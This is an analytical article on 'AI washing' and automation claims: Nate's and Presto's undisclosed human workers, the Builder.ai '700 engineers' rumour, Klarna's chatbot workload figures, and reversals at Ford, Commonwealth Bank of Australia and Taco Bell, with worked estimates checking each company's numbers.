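That fall Nate began to complete a significant portion of its orders with bots, a simpler kind of automation that works only on particular websites. Saniger had dismissed bots in his first pitch deck, saying they crash whenever a store changes its design or order flow. The bots presumably saved some labor and raised Nate's automation rate above zero. But investors thought they were paying for an app that could "buy anything, anywhere", which bots can't do because they need separate preparation for each store.

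In June 2022, The Information published an article that cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. Nate then failed to raise its next funding round. The company shut down in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly all of their investment.

Each of the two criminal charges carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. Saniger is free on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). In mid-2026 both cases were still at an early stage. The criminal court had set a September deadline for pretrial motions and a conference for November 5, 2026, according to *The First Real Test*, a review of the case by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The SEC's suit moved more slowly because the agency had to serve Saniger with the papers in Spain.

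### What Presto's 95% left out

Presto Automation, a California company, mainly sold tablets that let restaurant customers pay at the table. Around 2021 it began to remake itself as an AI company, and in September 2022 it went public by merging with a listed shell company. Its new product, Presto Voice, took orders at drive-throughs.

The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025), which Presto agreed to without admitting or denying the findings, describes how Presto Voice worked. At first, every unit Presto installed ran on software from another company, Hi Auto, although Presto called the technology its own. From September 2022, Presto also installed units running software it had developed itself. These turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to an agent abroad, who worked out what to put in the order and entered it. The system then read a confirmation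 aloud to the customer.

Presto's first software couldn't process any order without a human agent. In June 2023 the company began testing a version that could complete some orders alone.

| Software in Presto Voice | In use from | Orders that off-site agents entered |
|---|---|---|
| Hi Auto's | November 2021 or earlier | Unknown, though people gave some support |
| Presto's first version | September 2022 | 100% |
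| Presto's second version | June 2023, at a few restaurants | About 70% |

Presto claimed in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023 that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. In a January 2023 presentation, it reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. One executive had warned colleagues in October 2022 against using "automation rate" with customers because it implied that nobody was supervising. Another complained in January 2023 that Presto was advertising 95% accuracy when "AI is doing NONE of the work". That was a slight exaggeration, since the software did transcribe the customer's speech.

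Presto's way of counting makes some sense for a restaurant. A manager wants to know how often the drive-through will pull employees away from other jobs, and cares less about who does the work elsewhere. The restaurant could even save labor without any automation. If a lane takes 30 orders an hour and each takes a remote agent one minute, the agent is free half the time and might cover a second lane. But an investor in Presto needs to count the agents, because Presto has to pay them.

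After learning that the SEC was investigating, Presto corrected its claims in stages. In October 2023 it first acknowledged that off-site agents entered and corrected orders. On November 17 it disclosed that over 70% of orders needed an agent, which still made the product look more capable than it was. Four weeks later it explained that this figure came from the few restaurants testing the newer software and that agents handled every order at most of the others.

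Presto also disclosed that its non-intervention rate averaged 85% across the restaurants with its own software. Restaurant staff therefore stepped in on about 15% of orders, three times as often as the 95% figure implied, even though agents were entering most of the orders.

The SEC ordered Presto not to break the law again and considered its weak finances and its cooperation when accepting the settlement. The SEC imposed no civil penalty, according to The D&O Diary, a blog on corporate liability. The blog also quotes a securities lawyer who was "pretty sure" that this was the first AI-washing case against a company that files public reports. Presto had left the stock market by the time of the settlement. *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025) reports that the company sold its assets in December 2024 to a group led by the investment firm Remus Capital, and that the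 business continued as Presto Phoenix with $18 million in new capital.

Before the sale, Presto had also introduced a version called Pure AI, which works without off-site agents and passes any order it can't process to a restaurant employee, according to Verdict Foodservice. For that version, a non-intervention rate would measure the share of orders handled without human help, as Presto's investors had assumed it did all along.

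### Where the law draws the line

Nate and Presto could legally use people to fill orders. US securities law forbids a company to raise money with a material statement of fact that is false or that misleads by leaving something out. A statement is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Consumer protection law applies a broadly similar test to claims made to customers.

Nate could therefore have legally told investors that contractors placed its orders and that it hoped to automate the job. It allegedly broke the law by telling them that the app was "able to transact online without human intervention". Presto's case is subtler, because a rate can be correct under the company's own definition and still mislead people who don't know it. The SEC cites an analyst covering Presto's stock who had assumed the non-intervention rate treated all human help as intervention, and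 who would have considered the truth important when rating the shares.

The two cases also require different proof about what the company knew. For Presto's statements, the SEC applied a provision that covers carelessness, so it didn't have to show that anyone meant to deceive. In its suit against Saniger, the SEC alleges that he knew his statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The prosecutors have the hardest task because they must prove fraud beyond a reasonable doubt.

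These cases didn't need new legislation. In 2018 the SEC accused the blood-testing company Theranos of running most samples on modified commercial machines while promoting its own analyzer. The law firm Quinn Emanuel argues that the AI cases apply the same principle, that a company can't credit its technology with results it achieves by other, undisclosed means.

Enforcement over hidden human work still seems rare. Presto and Nate appear to be the only US securities cases from 2025 and 2026 that center on it. Presto settled, and the case against Saniger is the first over AI claims to head toward a trial. Even a conviction wouldn't resolve the harder question of whether a company can call its product automated when people handle a fifth of the work, because prosecutors put Nate's automation rate at effectively zero.

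### Why founders say it and investors believe it

Doing the work by hand at first, as the founders of Julie Desk did, is a sensible way to learn what to automate. Nate also seems to have tried to build what it advertised, since prosecutors acknowledge that Saniger acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it. A founder who expects the software to work in a few months may consider the word "automated" slightly premature rather than false. That excuse gets weaker with time, and Nate's lead engineers allegedly told Saniger more than once that they had no working AI.

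Companies are tempted to present human work as AI because investors will pay far more for software that competitors lack and that can grow without hiring. If an assistant earning $4 an hour spent three minutes on each order, Nate would have paid about 20 cents in wages per order. Plenty of businesses could afford that, but any rival could hire a similar call center, and ten times as many orders would need roughly ten times as many assistants.

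A founder who has raised money on a false claim has a strong reason to repeat it, because telling investors the truth would mean admitting that the earlier claim was false. When Nate sought more money in 2021, Saniger allegedly didn't correct the figures he had given the first two funds, and one of them invested another $5.4 million.

Presto's executives relied on people more deliberately. One executive wrote in January 2022 that the company would switch to its own software only after it had "nailed" the use of humans in the loop and could match its supplier's accuracy. Presto later reduced the human agents' role, but its first product was designed to depend on them. The company was still using that product at most customer sites when it raised $9.5 million from private investors in May 2023, after receiving almost $50 million from an earlier share sale tied to its merger.

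Nate's investors made some checks. Before one fund invested, one of its employees bought something through the app. The purchase went through, but it would have done so whether software or a person placed the order. Saniger allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure that test purchases succeeded. He also gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could promptly complete any orders those people placed later.

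Talking to Nate's staff might not have helped either, because most employees didn't know how the company filled orders. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate, calling the data a trade secret, and told the automation engineers not to discuss their progress with colleagues.

Saniger's answer about the failure rate should have prompted another question, though. The investor had asked about failures "today", but Saniger gave a range that assumed Nate's users represented "the entire world", which sounds more like an estimate than a measurement. An investor could have asked for the previous month's order records. An investor could also have easily tested the 10-second claim by placing a few hundred orders from unfamiliar accounts and timing them.

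The contractors' wages would have been another clue, but a less conclusive one, because AI companies often pay people to label data. After the 2022 article, Saniger allegedly said that Nate used people only for tasks such as labeling and checking payments, and for completing purchases in certain "edge cases". An investor would have had to trace individual orders to find out whether that was true.

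Presto's investors had less excuse to rely on a demonstration, since the company was filing public reports. After reading Presto's materials and meeting its executives, one asset manager learned in December 2022 that Presto Voice had only one commercial deployment and brought in a tiny share of revenue. The manager told Presto that anyone who found this out late would probably never invest. But the SEC doesn't suggest that the manager discovered the human agents.

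### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

Builder.ai, a Microsoft-backed London company, built apps to order for businesses. Customers described what they wanted to an assistant called Natasha. In the company's 2021 pitch, Natasha promised that "me and my network of geeks" would build the app, so customers had at least been told that people took part.

Soon after Builder.ai collapsed in May 2025, a post on X claimed that its AI had really been 700 engineers in India. The Financial Times traced the story to this post, by a self-described crypto enthusiast with no record of reporting. A finance writer shared the claim with more than 500,000 LinkedIn followers, and news outlets repeated it. In the headline of *Builder.ai Collapses*, IBTimes UK described the AI as "'Actually Indians' Pretending to Be Bots".

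The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, had also repeated the claim but published a correction, *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*, after conversations with former Builder.ai engineers. The engineers said that a team of about 15, mostly in Britain, had built a working code generator. It used GPT and Claude models to plan a task, write tests and generate the code, and submitted the result only if the tests passed. The process took a few minutes.

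Builder.ai did use between 500 and 1,000 other developers, hired through outsourcing firms in countries including Vietnam, Romania, Ukraine and Poland as well as India. They built customers' apps with the help of the company's software, and they are probably the source of the number 700. Another 300 engineers on its own staff worked on internal tools, including substitutes for Zoom and Slack, which the company could have bought instead.

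The Pragmatic Engineer adds that the hoax would have made little sense, because a person might need 10 to 30 minutes to write the code for one request, and customers would have noticed the delay. By 2024, language models could write good code much faster, so anyone told to match an AI's speed would have used a language model.

The former engineers have an interest in clearing their names, since some feared the story would hurt their careers. But their account is detailed and fits both the company's 2021 pitch and its 2024 videos of the code generator, which makes it much better evidence than an anonymous-looking post with no source.

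The engineers' account doesn't show how much of each app the software wrote. Builder.ai was working on more than 500 client apps in 2024, so it had roughly one or two outsourced developers per app. An ordinary software agency might need about as many, so people probably still did a large share of the work, even though they weren't pretending to be a chatbot.

The company's finances better explain its collapse. In October 2024 it took a $50 million loan from the Israeli lender Viola Credit. Creditors had seen a forecast of $220 million in sales for that year, but actual sales were about $50 million, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025). Provisional accounts also cut the 2023 figure from $180 million to about $45 million and raised the possibility that some sales were bogus, according to DealStreetAsia's *Potentially bogus sales, revised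 down revenues triggered Builder.ai collapse*, which relays Financial Times reporting. The 2023 revision looks worse because that year was already over, so optimism about future sales can't explain the gap.

In May 2025 Viola seized $37 million from Builder.ai's accounts. The company couldn't freely use the remaining $5 million because of India's currency controls, and it could no longer pay its staff, according to Silicon Canals. Federal prosecutors in New York had already asked for documents, including accounting policies and a list of customers, according to Bloomberg's *US Prosecutors Sought Builder.ai Data After Sales Overstated* (2025). The request suggests that they were interested in the sales figures.

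The founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, had lost his job as chief executive earlier in 2025. He also faces money-laundering allegations in India, but these concern funds from Videocon, a bankrupt electronics conglomerate, according to Laffaz's *India’s ED Files Criminal Complaint Against Builder.ai Founder Sachin Dev Duggal*.

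## Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a company best known for letting shoppers pay later, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost cutting had lowered quality and that Klarna was recruiting people again. The new program had only two people at the time, and Klarna meant them to replace outsourced agents rather than software. The story still became a popular example of AI failing to replace workers. By November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 agents.

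### What the 2024 figures measured

The assistant chats with customers in Klarna's app. After it had been live worldwide for a month, Klarna (2024) published these results:

| Claim | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of customer service chats, or 2.3 million | Conversations the assistant had | Phone calls, and how many chats it passed to a person |
| Work of 700 full-time agents | Klarna's estimate of the labor replaced | How Klarna worked it out |
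| Under 2 minutes to resolve an issue, down from 11 | The customer's time | Whether the questions were equally hard |
| 25% fewer repeat inquiries | How often customers came back | The original rate, and customers who gave up |
| Satisfaction on par with human agents | Customers' ratings | The ratings themselves |
| $40 million more profit in 2024 | A forecast after one month | The assumptions behind it |

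The fall from 11 minutes to 2 doesn't show that the assistant did the same job five times as fast, because chatbots are best at short, repetitive questions and the longer cases tend to go to people. Klarna also doesn't say whether the 11 minutes included waiting for an agent. If it did, part of the improvement came from removing the queue, which helps customers but saves no labor.

The figure of 700 agents looks reasonable by comparison. If a full-time agent works about 160 hours a month:

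2.3 million chats ÷ 700 agents = about 3,300 chats per agent

160 hours ÷ 3,300 chats = about 2.9 minutes per chat

If Klarna had simply multiplied the number of chats by 11 minutes, it would have claimed that the assistant did the work of about 2,600 agents. It may have accounted for agents who handle several chats at once, or given the assistant less credit for chats that a person had to finish.

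Some chats certainly ended with a human agent. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tried the assistant in 2024, found that it recited Klarna's documentation accurately and quickly handed over to human support. He called it "basically a filter" in a post quoted in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025). A filter can still save a good deal of labor if many customers only need information from the documentation. But Klarna's release doesn't separate the chats that the assistant resolved from the others it took part in.

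### Why 700 agents were not 700 dismissals

Most of the people who answer Klarna's customers work for other companies. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* describes outsourcing customer service as a strategic choice and says the outsourced agents are not part of its workforce. When the assistant took over some of their work, Klarna could buy less from its suppliers without dismissing any of its own employees. The suppliers could then move agents to other clients or let them go.

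No public count exists of how many people lost their jobs. Yet in August 2026, *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* (Chum, 2026) still told Polish readers that Klarna had dismissed 700 employees. Investors expected the technology to hurt call centers, and shares in Teleperformance, a large call center operator, fell sharply after Klarna's announcement.

Siemiatkowski said in May 2025 that Klarna used a "few thousand" outsourced agents. If that meant 2,000 to 4,000 full-time agents, the assistant was doing about 15 to 26% of the total work, even though it handled two-thirds of the chats. People still answered the phone calls and presumably dealt with most of the difficult chats.

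Klarna's own workforce fell from 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 to 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to Banking Dive (2025). Klarna attributed much of the decline to AI. But more than half of it came before the assistant launched, and the totals leave out the outsourced agents, so these figures are poor evidence of how the assistant affected customer service jobs.

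### What Klarna announced in May 2025

Siemiatkowski announced the change in a Bloomberg interview, which The Star republished as *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). He said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how Klarna organized the work, and that this had lowered quality. He also said customers should know that "there will be always a human if you want".

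He may not have been blaming the assistant. After its valuation collapsed in 2022, Klarna had cut costs both by using more AI and by outsourcing more of its operations. His remedy was to invest in "the quality of the human support", which suggests that the outsourced service was at least part of the problem.

The plan was also more about outsourcing than AI. Klarna was testing what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type of setup", in which people log in from home and choose their own hours. He hoped to attract students, people in rural areas and enthusiastic Klarna users. Pay started at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour. Klarna planned for these workers to eventually replace its outsourced agents. *After AI offensive*, from heise online, pointed out that this was insourcing and that Klarna's customers had never had to rely on AI alone.

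Two of the new agents were working when Siemiatkowski gave the interview, and Klarna has apparently never published a larger number. The program may have grown, but Klarna was still outsourcing customer service at the end of 2025. Its annual report lists no employees without guaranteed hours at that date. This doesn't prove that the program had ended, because Klarna called the new agents freelancers and may not count them as employees.

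Siemiatkowski expected Klarna's workforce to fall from about 3,000 to 2,500 within a year as people left, and he did not announce a general return to hiring. A spokesperson told Ivanova that, apart from the freelance agents, Klarna was still not replacing employees who left and was "very much still AI-first".

The coverage gave a very different impression. IBTimes UK's *Klarna Slashed 40% of its Staff for AI* described Klarna as "scrambling to rehire humans" and concluded that AI can't match people in customer-facing jobs. The 40% is roughly the fall in Klarna's own employees since 2022, a loss of about 2,100 jobs. Few of those jobs can have been in outsourced customer service, but the headline connected them with a program that employed two people.

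### The assistant's workload since then

In November 2025 Siemiatkowski told investors that the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved Klarna $60 million (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). If Klarna had been moving work from the assistant back to people, the agent figure should have fallen.

The 22% increase doesn't show that the assistant had become more capable, though. Klarna's active customers grew by 23%, from 93 million at the end of 2024 to 114 million in the third quarter of 2025. Unless customers had started to need help less often, the assistant was doing about the same share of the work.

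Klarna's other figures don't show improvement over time either. In May 2025 a spokesperson said the assistant handled two-thirds of "all customer inquiries", had improved response times by 82% and had cut repeat issues by 25%. The 82% matches the fall from 11 minutes to 2 reported for the assistant's first month in 2024, so these look like the same results restated. The original two-thirds claim, however, covered only chats.

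Klarna has apparently published no estimate newer than 853. Readers of any future estimate will need to check which assistant it covers, because in November 2026 the company introduced a personal shopping assistant with almost the same name as its customer service assistant (Klarna, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026).

### Costs and headcount

Klarna reports customer service together with other operations, so outsiders can't see exactly what it spends on service. Fintech Takes (2025) found that the combined cost fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The $37 million drop in 2024 is close to the $40 million Klarna had predicted from the assistant, but the cost had fallen by $47 million the year before, when there was no assistant.

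Adjusting for growth makes little difference. Relative to the value of purchases made through Klarna, the cost fell by about a quarter in each of the two years. The assistant didn't start this decline, but it may have kept it going when it would otherwise have stopped.

Costs have risen since then, but more slowly than purchases. The table combines Customer Experience Dive's figures for the third quarter of 2025 with figures from Klarna's *Form 6-K* (2026) and second-quarter results (Klarna, 2026). Klarna's accounting basis differs between releases, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

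| Quarter | Service and operations cost a year earlier | Cost in the quarter | Growth in purchases | Change in cost per dollar of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $42 million | $50 million | 25% | −5% |
| Q4 2025 | $46 million | $51 million | 32% | −16% |
| Q2 2026 | $51 million | $58 million | 18% | −4% |

A rough cost per transaction is also possible. Klarna processed about 3.0 million transactions a day in the year to June 2025, and it reported 3.8 million a day in its results for the second quarter of 2026:

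$51 million ÷ (3.0 million × 91 days) = about 18.7 cents

$58 million ÷ (3.8 million × 91 days) = about 16.8 cents

That is a fall of 10%, but part of it probably comes from a change in what customers buy. The number of people using Klarna's payment card rose from 1.3 million to 6.5 million over the same year, and an everyday card purchase is likely to prompt fewer questions than, for example, an online order that the customer wants to return. The cost per active customer rose by about 5%.

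These figures fit a service that is still getting somewhat more efficient, but much more slowly than in 2023 and 2024. Better-paid human support could be one reason for the slowdown, although two new agents can't account for an extra $7 million a quarter. Other possible reasons are higher call volumes, exchange rates and costs unrelated to customer service.

Klarna's own headcount kept falling, from 3,422 at the end of 2024 to 2,795 a year later, an 18% drop. Klarna hasn't said whether the number of outsourced agents also fell. That number would better show how much human labor the service still needs.

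### Whether customers noticed

Klarna's claims about quality are hard to reconcile. Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg in early May 2025 that quality had suffered. Later that month, Klarna claimed in its first-quarter earnings report that customer satisfaction had not dropped after the assistant's launch, and in November it again rated the assistant "on-par" with human agents.

Quality could have fallen even if the assistant's ratings matched those of human agents, because the assistant may have handled easier questions. Suppose human agents satisfy 90% of customers with simple questions and 70% of those with hard ones. If they handle equal numbers of each, they satisfy 80% overall. An assistant that handles only simple questions and satisfies 80% of customers would get the same rating, even though human agents do better on those questions.

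The claim that satisfaction didn't drop avoids this problem if it is based on all customers before and after the launch. But an average could still hide a worse experience for the minority with complicated problems. Klarna surveys customers after chats and phone calls with its first-line support about whether it resolved their issue and how satisfied they were. Its annual report describes this method but gives no scores. Klarna also promoted a net promoter score of 73, but that measures how likely customers are to recommend the company as a whole, so it is weak evidence about the assistant.

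Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers complained of generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle more nuanced questions. Leggett called Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment" and wondered whether it had presented its savings with its stock market listing in mind. Klarna did have a motive, since lower costs through AI were a large part of its pitch to investors before going public in September 2025. Leggett's account of the complaints is plausible and agrees with Orosz's test, but it doesn't include a number either.

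### A failure corrected or a division of labor adjusted

One reading of these events is that Klarna replaced people with AI, found that the AI wasn't good enough and had to bring people back. Siemiatkowski's admission about quality is the best evidence for this reading, since executives rarely volunteer such things shortly before selling shares. The complaints Leggett describes also support it.

The other reading is that Klarna kept the assistant on routine questions and decided to offer better human help with the rest. The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) reports that Siemiatkowski was by then stressing better products as well as productivity. According to a TickerTrends transcript of the November earnings call, Klarna's management justified spending more on service by arguing that AI agents will soon make it easy for customers to switch providers,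 so companies can forget about "customer service minimization".

The figures support the second reading. The assistant's reported workload grew with the business, Klarna's payroll kept shrinking, and the only confirmed hires were two people meant to replace other workers. "Automation reversal" is a poor description of what happened, because there is no good evidence that people took work back from the assistant on any meaningful scale.

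But the first reading is partly right. Klarna had probably cut spending on human support too far, and it had encouraged people to expect AI to do more than handle routine questions. In February 2025 Siemiatkowski said that AI could "already do all of the jobs that we, as humans, do", but three months later he promised customers that they would be able to talk to a person.

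## Reversals at Ford, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Taco Bell

In June 2026 Ford said that its automated quality systems had disappointed and that it had added about 350 veteran engineers over three years. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts after launching a voice bot in 2025, then withdrew them within weeks. Taco Bell reconsidered its AI order taker in August 2025 but has since expanded it to hundreds more restaurants. In *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants ...*, Bussewitz (2026) reports that rehiring after AI job cuts is now called the "AI boomerang". None of these three cases fits the term well, because Ford never said it had dismissed engineers to make room for AI, the bank's staff had apparently not left yet, and Taco Bell kept the software.

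### Who Ford's 350 engineers were

Ford told reporters about the engineers it had hired the day before a quality survey ranked it first among mainstream car brands. Chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra said Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted, according to a Bloomberg report that TTNews carried as *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*. Many of the engineers, whom Ford calls "gray beards", had worked there before, and others came from its suppliers.

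Some outlets wrongly presented this as a story about layoffs. Ziegler (2026), in *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs*, reported that Ford had hired 300 engineers "after laying them off for AI". Gadget Review's headline was "Ford Fired Its Best Engineers, Let AI Take Over, Then Brought Them Back". The error also appears in a database of AI incidents, where the OECD's AI-generated entry *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026) states that Ford replaced experienced engineers with AI. The software behind the entry classified seven of the 11 articles it lists as describing an "AI incident" and the other four as not. It classified two Bloomberg articles differently, although they appear to be the same report.

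Ford's statements don't support the layoff story. Some of the 350 had never left Ford, and the former employees among them could have retired or changed jobs. Ford told Motor1 that it had added the 350 "through internal promotions or new talent", and the site then revised its story and headline, as Rosenholtz notes in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*. Ford (2026) mentions "roughly 300" hires, so perhaps 50 of the 350 were promotions. Ford has apparently not said how many of the 350 had worked there before.

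The word "inspectors" in Bloomberg's headline is also misleading. The veterans run mandatory weekly reviews in which they look for weaknesses in a design before it reaches the factory. They don't check finished cars and have no daily production duties.

### What the software was missing

Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought that AI supplied with its design requirements would produce a high-quality product. Requirements specify what a part must do, but they leave out much of what engineers learn from parts that met every requirement and still failed. An engineer might remember, for example, that a certain kind of clip worked loose after two winters on an earlier truck. This knowledge is called tacit because people use it without having written it down.

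Ford mainly blames a loss of tacit knowledge. Poon said the company had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers and needed them to train its AI tools. The veterans have since reprogrammed some of those tools. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, told Bussewitz that organizations spend too little time working out where people add value. But Ford has apparently not published which defects its tools missed, so the models themselves may also have been poor.

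Ford still uses AI for much of its inspection work. Ordinary smartphones on its assembly lines check items such as hose and electrical connections, and the system alerts an operator if it detects a fault. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the system is used in 33 plants with more than 1,000 cameras. The cameras can detect a badly attached hose, but they can't detect that engineers chose the wrong hose, so they don't do the veterans' job. Ford credits both the cameras and the veterans for its better quality.

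The people Ford brought back teach junior engineers and run the design reviews, as well as helping to train the AI. Rosenholtz suggests that they are back only temporarily, to train their own replacements, but Ford hasn't said that any of their work is temporary.

Ford partially reversed its automation by putting more people on quality work after relying too heavily on software. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that work the software had been doing.

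### Ford's quality ranking and savings

The survey asks buyers about problems in their first 90 days of ownership. Ford owners reported 152 problems per 100 vehicles, the lowest figure for any mainstream brand, according to JD Power (2026). That was 41 fewer than the year before, when Ford was slightly worse than the industry average. The industry average fell by 17 over the same period, from 192 to 175.

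It is hard to say how much of that gain came from the veterans, because Ford also replaced about two-thirds of its senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing, brought suppliers into the design process earlier and overhauled its software testing. Ford says its infotainment systems did 11 points better than the industry average. If that figure uses the same scale as Ford's overall 23-point lead over the industry, infotainment accounts for almost half of the lead, and hardware design reviews probably contributed little to that part.

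A 90-day survey also can't show how the cars will hold up. In 2025 Ford set a record for recalls in a single year, and it was still the most recalled automaker in the US when it topped the survey. Galhotra describes recalls as a "lagging indicator", which is reasonable because many involve cars designed years ago.

Chief executive Jim Farley said that lower warranty and recall costs were contributing "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars". Rosenholtz credits the engineers with this, but Rogelberg's fuller quotation shows that Farley was talking about quality costs in general. Whiston (2026) gives some outside support to the claim that those costs are under control, writing in *Ford Earnings*, an analyst's note from October, that Ford is doing a good job on the warranty costs it can control.

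The veterans would be worth hiring even if they produced only a quarter of the $300 million in annual savings. If each costs Ford $200,000 a year, all 350 cost $70 million.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, said it would cut 45 customer service roles after introducing a voice bot. The bot triages incoming calls (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). The 45 roles were among 90 the bank planned to cut (Campbell, 2025, *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts*). The bank argued that automating simple queries would let staff concentrate on complex ones, and said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week.

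Commonwealth Bank staff, however, said that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union says it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank repeatedly refused to be open about its call volumes.

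On August 21 the bank apologized and let the affected staff choose whether to stay, move to another role or leave. It said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", iTnews reported in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that the bank also conceded that workloads had increased.

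The union had an interest in finding that the bank still needed its members, and it relied on their reports rather than a count of calls. But the bank could have produced a count and instead conceded the point. Calls therefore probably did increase, as the union said, though we don't know by how much.

The bank's own figure was also too small to justify the cuts. A full-time week in Australia is usually 38 hours:

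45 jobs × 38 hours = 1,710 hours a week

1,710 hours ÷ 2,000 calls = about 51 minutes per call

Few calls to a bank take 51 minutes. At eight minutes each, 2,000 calls would occupy about seven full-time employees. The bot could have saved more time by shortening the calls it passed on, for instance by first finding out what the customer wanted, but the bank doesn't seem to have claimed this.

Julia Angrisano, the union's national secretary, warned that banks were using AI to justify cost cutting, according to The Market Online. That would be AI washing. The gap between seven jobs and 45 makes the suspicion reasonable, but a careless estimate would explain the gap just as well.

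### How a misread workload creates a false saving

The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. If a bot resolves 2,000 calls a week, staff don't have to answer those, but the total number of calls can still rise if customers call more often. The bot also tends to take the easiest calls, so the remaining ones take longer on average.

A hypothetical call center starts with 50,000 calls a week. Its managers assume that a bot will handle calls of average length and that demand will stay the same. Instead, the bot handles two-minute calls, and demand grows by 6%.

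| | Before the bot | What managers expect | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls received per week | 50,000 | 50,000 | 53,000 |
| Calls the bot resolves | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Calls people answer | 50,000 | 48,000 | 51,000 |
| Average length of those calls | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | about 6.2 minutes |
| Hours people spend on calls | 5,000 | 4,800 | about 5,230 |

The managers plan to save 200 hours a week, but their staff end up working 230 hours more than before. The bot resolves exactly as many calls as the managers expected, and the workload would have been 67 hours higher without it. If the managers cut staff as planned, they will be about 430 hours short each week, the equivalent of 11 full-time jobs.

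The saving on salaries is then false because the work remains. The call center covers it with overtime and team leaders' time, or its customers wait longer. A manager who looks only at the payroll for the eliminated jobs will still see a saving.

Commonwealth Bank got its workload estimate wrong. Its staff had been answering calls the whole time, so the bank reversed a layoff rather than an automation, and nothing in its apology suggests that it was withdrawing the bot. There is little public evidence about how well the bot worked, which makes the case weak evidence about what voice bots can do. It is good evidence that a company can announce AI job cuts without having measured the work properly.

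### Taco Bell's order taker

Taco Bell had voice AI at about 100 US drive-throughs in 2024 and more than 500 by August 2025. The Wall Street Journal then reported that customers were complaining of glitches, felt uncomfortable with the system and were playing tricks on it, including one who ordered 18,000 cups of water. Dane Mathews, the chain's technology chief, acknowledged good and bad experiences and said the company was considering which tasks to leave to people, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Finds Voice AI Still Needs a Human Touch*.

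The order for 18,000 cups of water is an example of software failing on a rare input. An employee would know at once that it was a joke, but software trained on ordinary orders may handle 18,000 cups the same way as two unless someone has set a limit. Setting a limit is easy, so the prank shows that Taco Bell had overlooked a safeguard but reveals little else about the technology.

The research firm Intouch Insight ran a better test in 2025, when it sent mystery shoppers to three chains. Employees stepped in on 22% of the 120 visits where AI took the order. The rate was 30% at Taco Bell, 33% at Wendy's and 3% at Bojangles, according to The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion shows the drive-thru has entered a new phase*. The article reads like promotion for Hi Auto, which supplies Bojangles, but the figures come from Intouch Insight.

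The overall rate equals the unweighted average of the three chains' rates, so each chain probably had about 40 visits. With a sample that small, Taco Bell's true rate could have been from about 16 to 44%. Even the low end is too high for pranks alone to explain, so the software must also have struggled with fairly ordinary orders. The gap between Taco Bell and Bojangles is too big to be due to chance.

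Shoppers can notice only help from restaurant employees. They would have missed any off-site agents like those behind Presto's 95% figure, although nothing suggests that these three chains used them.

Taco Bell continued to use voice AI, and at the end of June 2026 it extended its agreement with the voice AI company Omilia, whose software was by then running in more than 890 restaurants in 38 states, according to FER's *Taco Bell Expands Voice AI at US Drive-Thrus*. It is unclear whether Omilia's software was responsible for the trouble in 2025. Restaurant Dive reports that Taco Bell's parent company, Yum Brands, developed a different system with the chipmaker Nvidia that year and installed it in about 500 restaurants. Different software may therefore account for part of the change since then.

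Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Yum! Brands executive pushes back against AI hate* that Yum's chief legal officer, Erika Burkhardt, said in October 2026 that the AI was helping restaurants keep their staff by making the job easier. Better retention would be valuable because workers in US hotels and restaurants quit at a rate of 3.5% a month in August, or about 42 resignations a year for every 100 jobs. But the retention claim rests on comparing restaurants that use the system with others that don't, and those that use it may simply have better managers. Omilia also says that orders take no longer than with a person.

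Neither company appears to have said how many hours of work the system saves or published a newer intervention rate. The hours matter because an employee who has to step in on three of every ten orders must stay near the headset, and may have to listen to the other seven as well. At another chain, Checkers & Rally's, AI takes 1.1 million drive-through orders a month, and orders that need help from the crew have fallen by half since January, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026).

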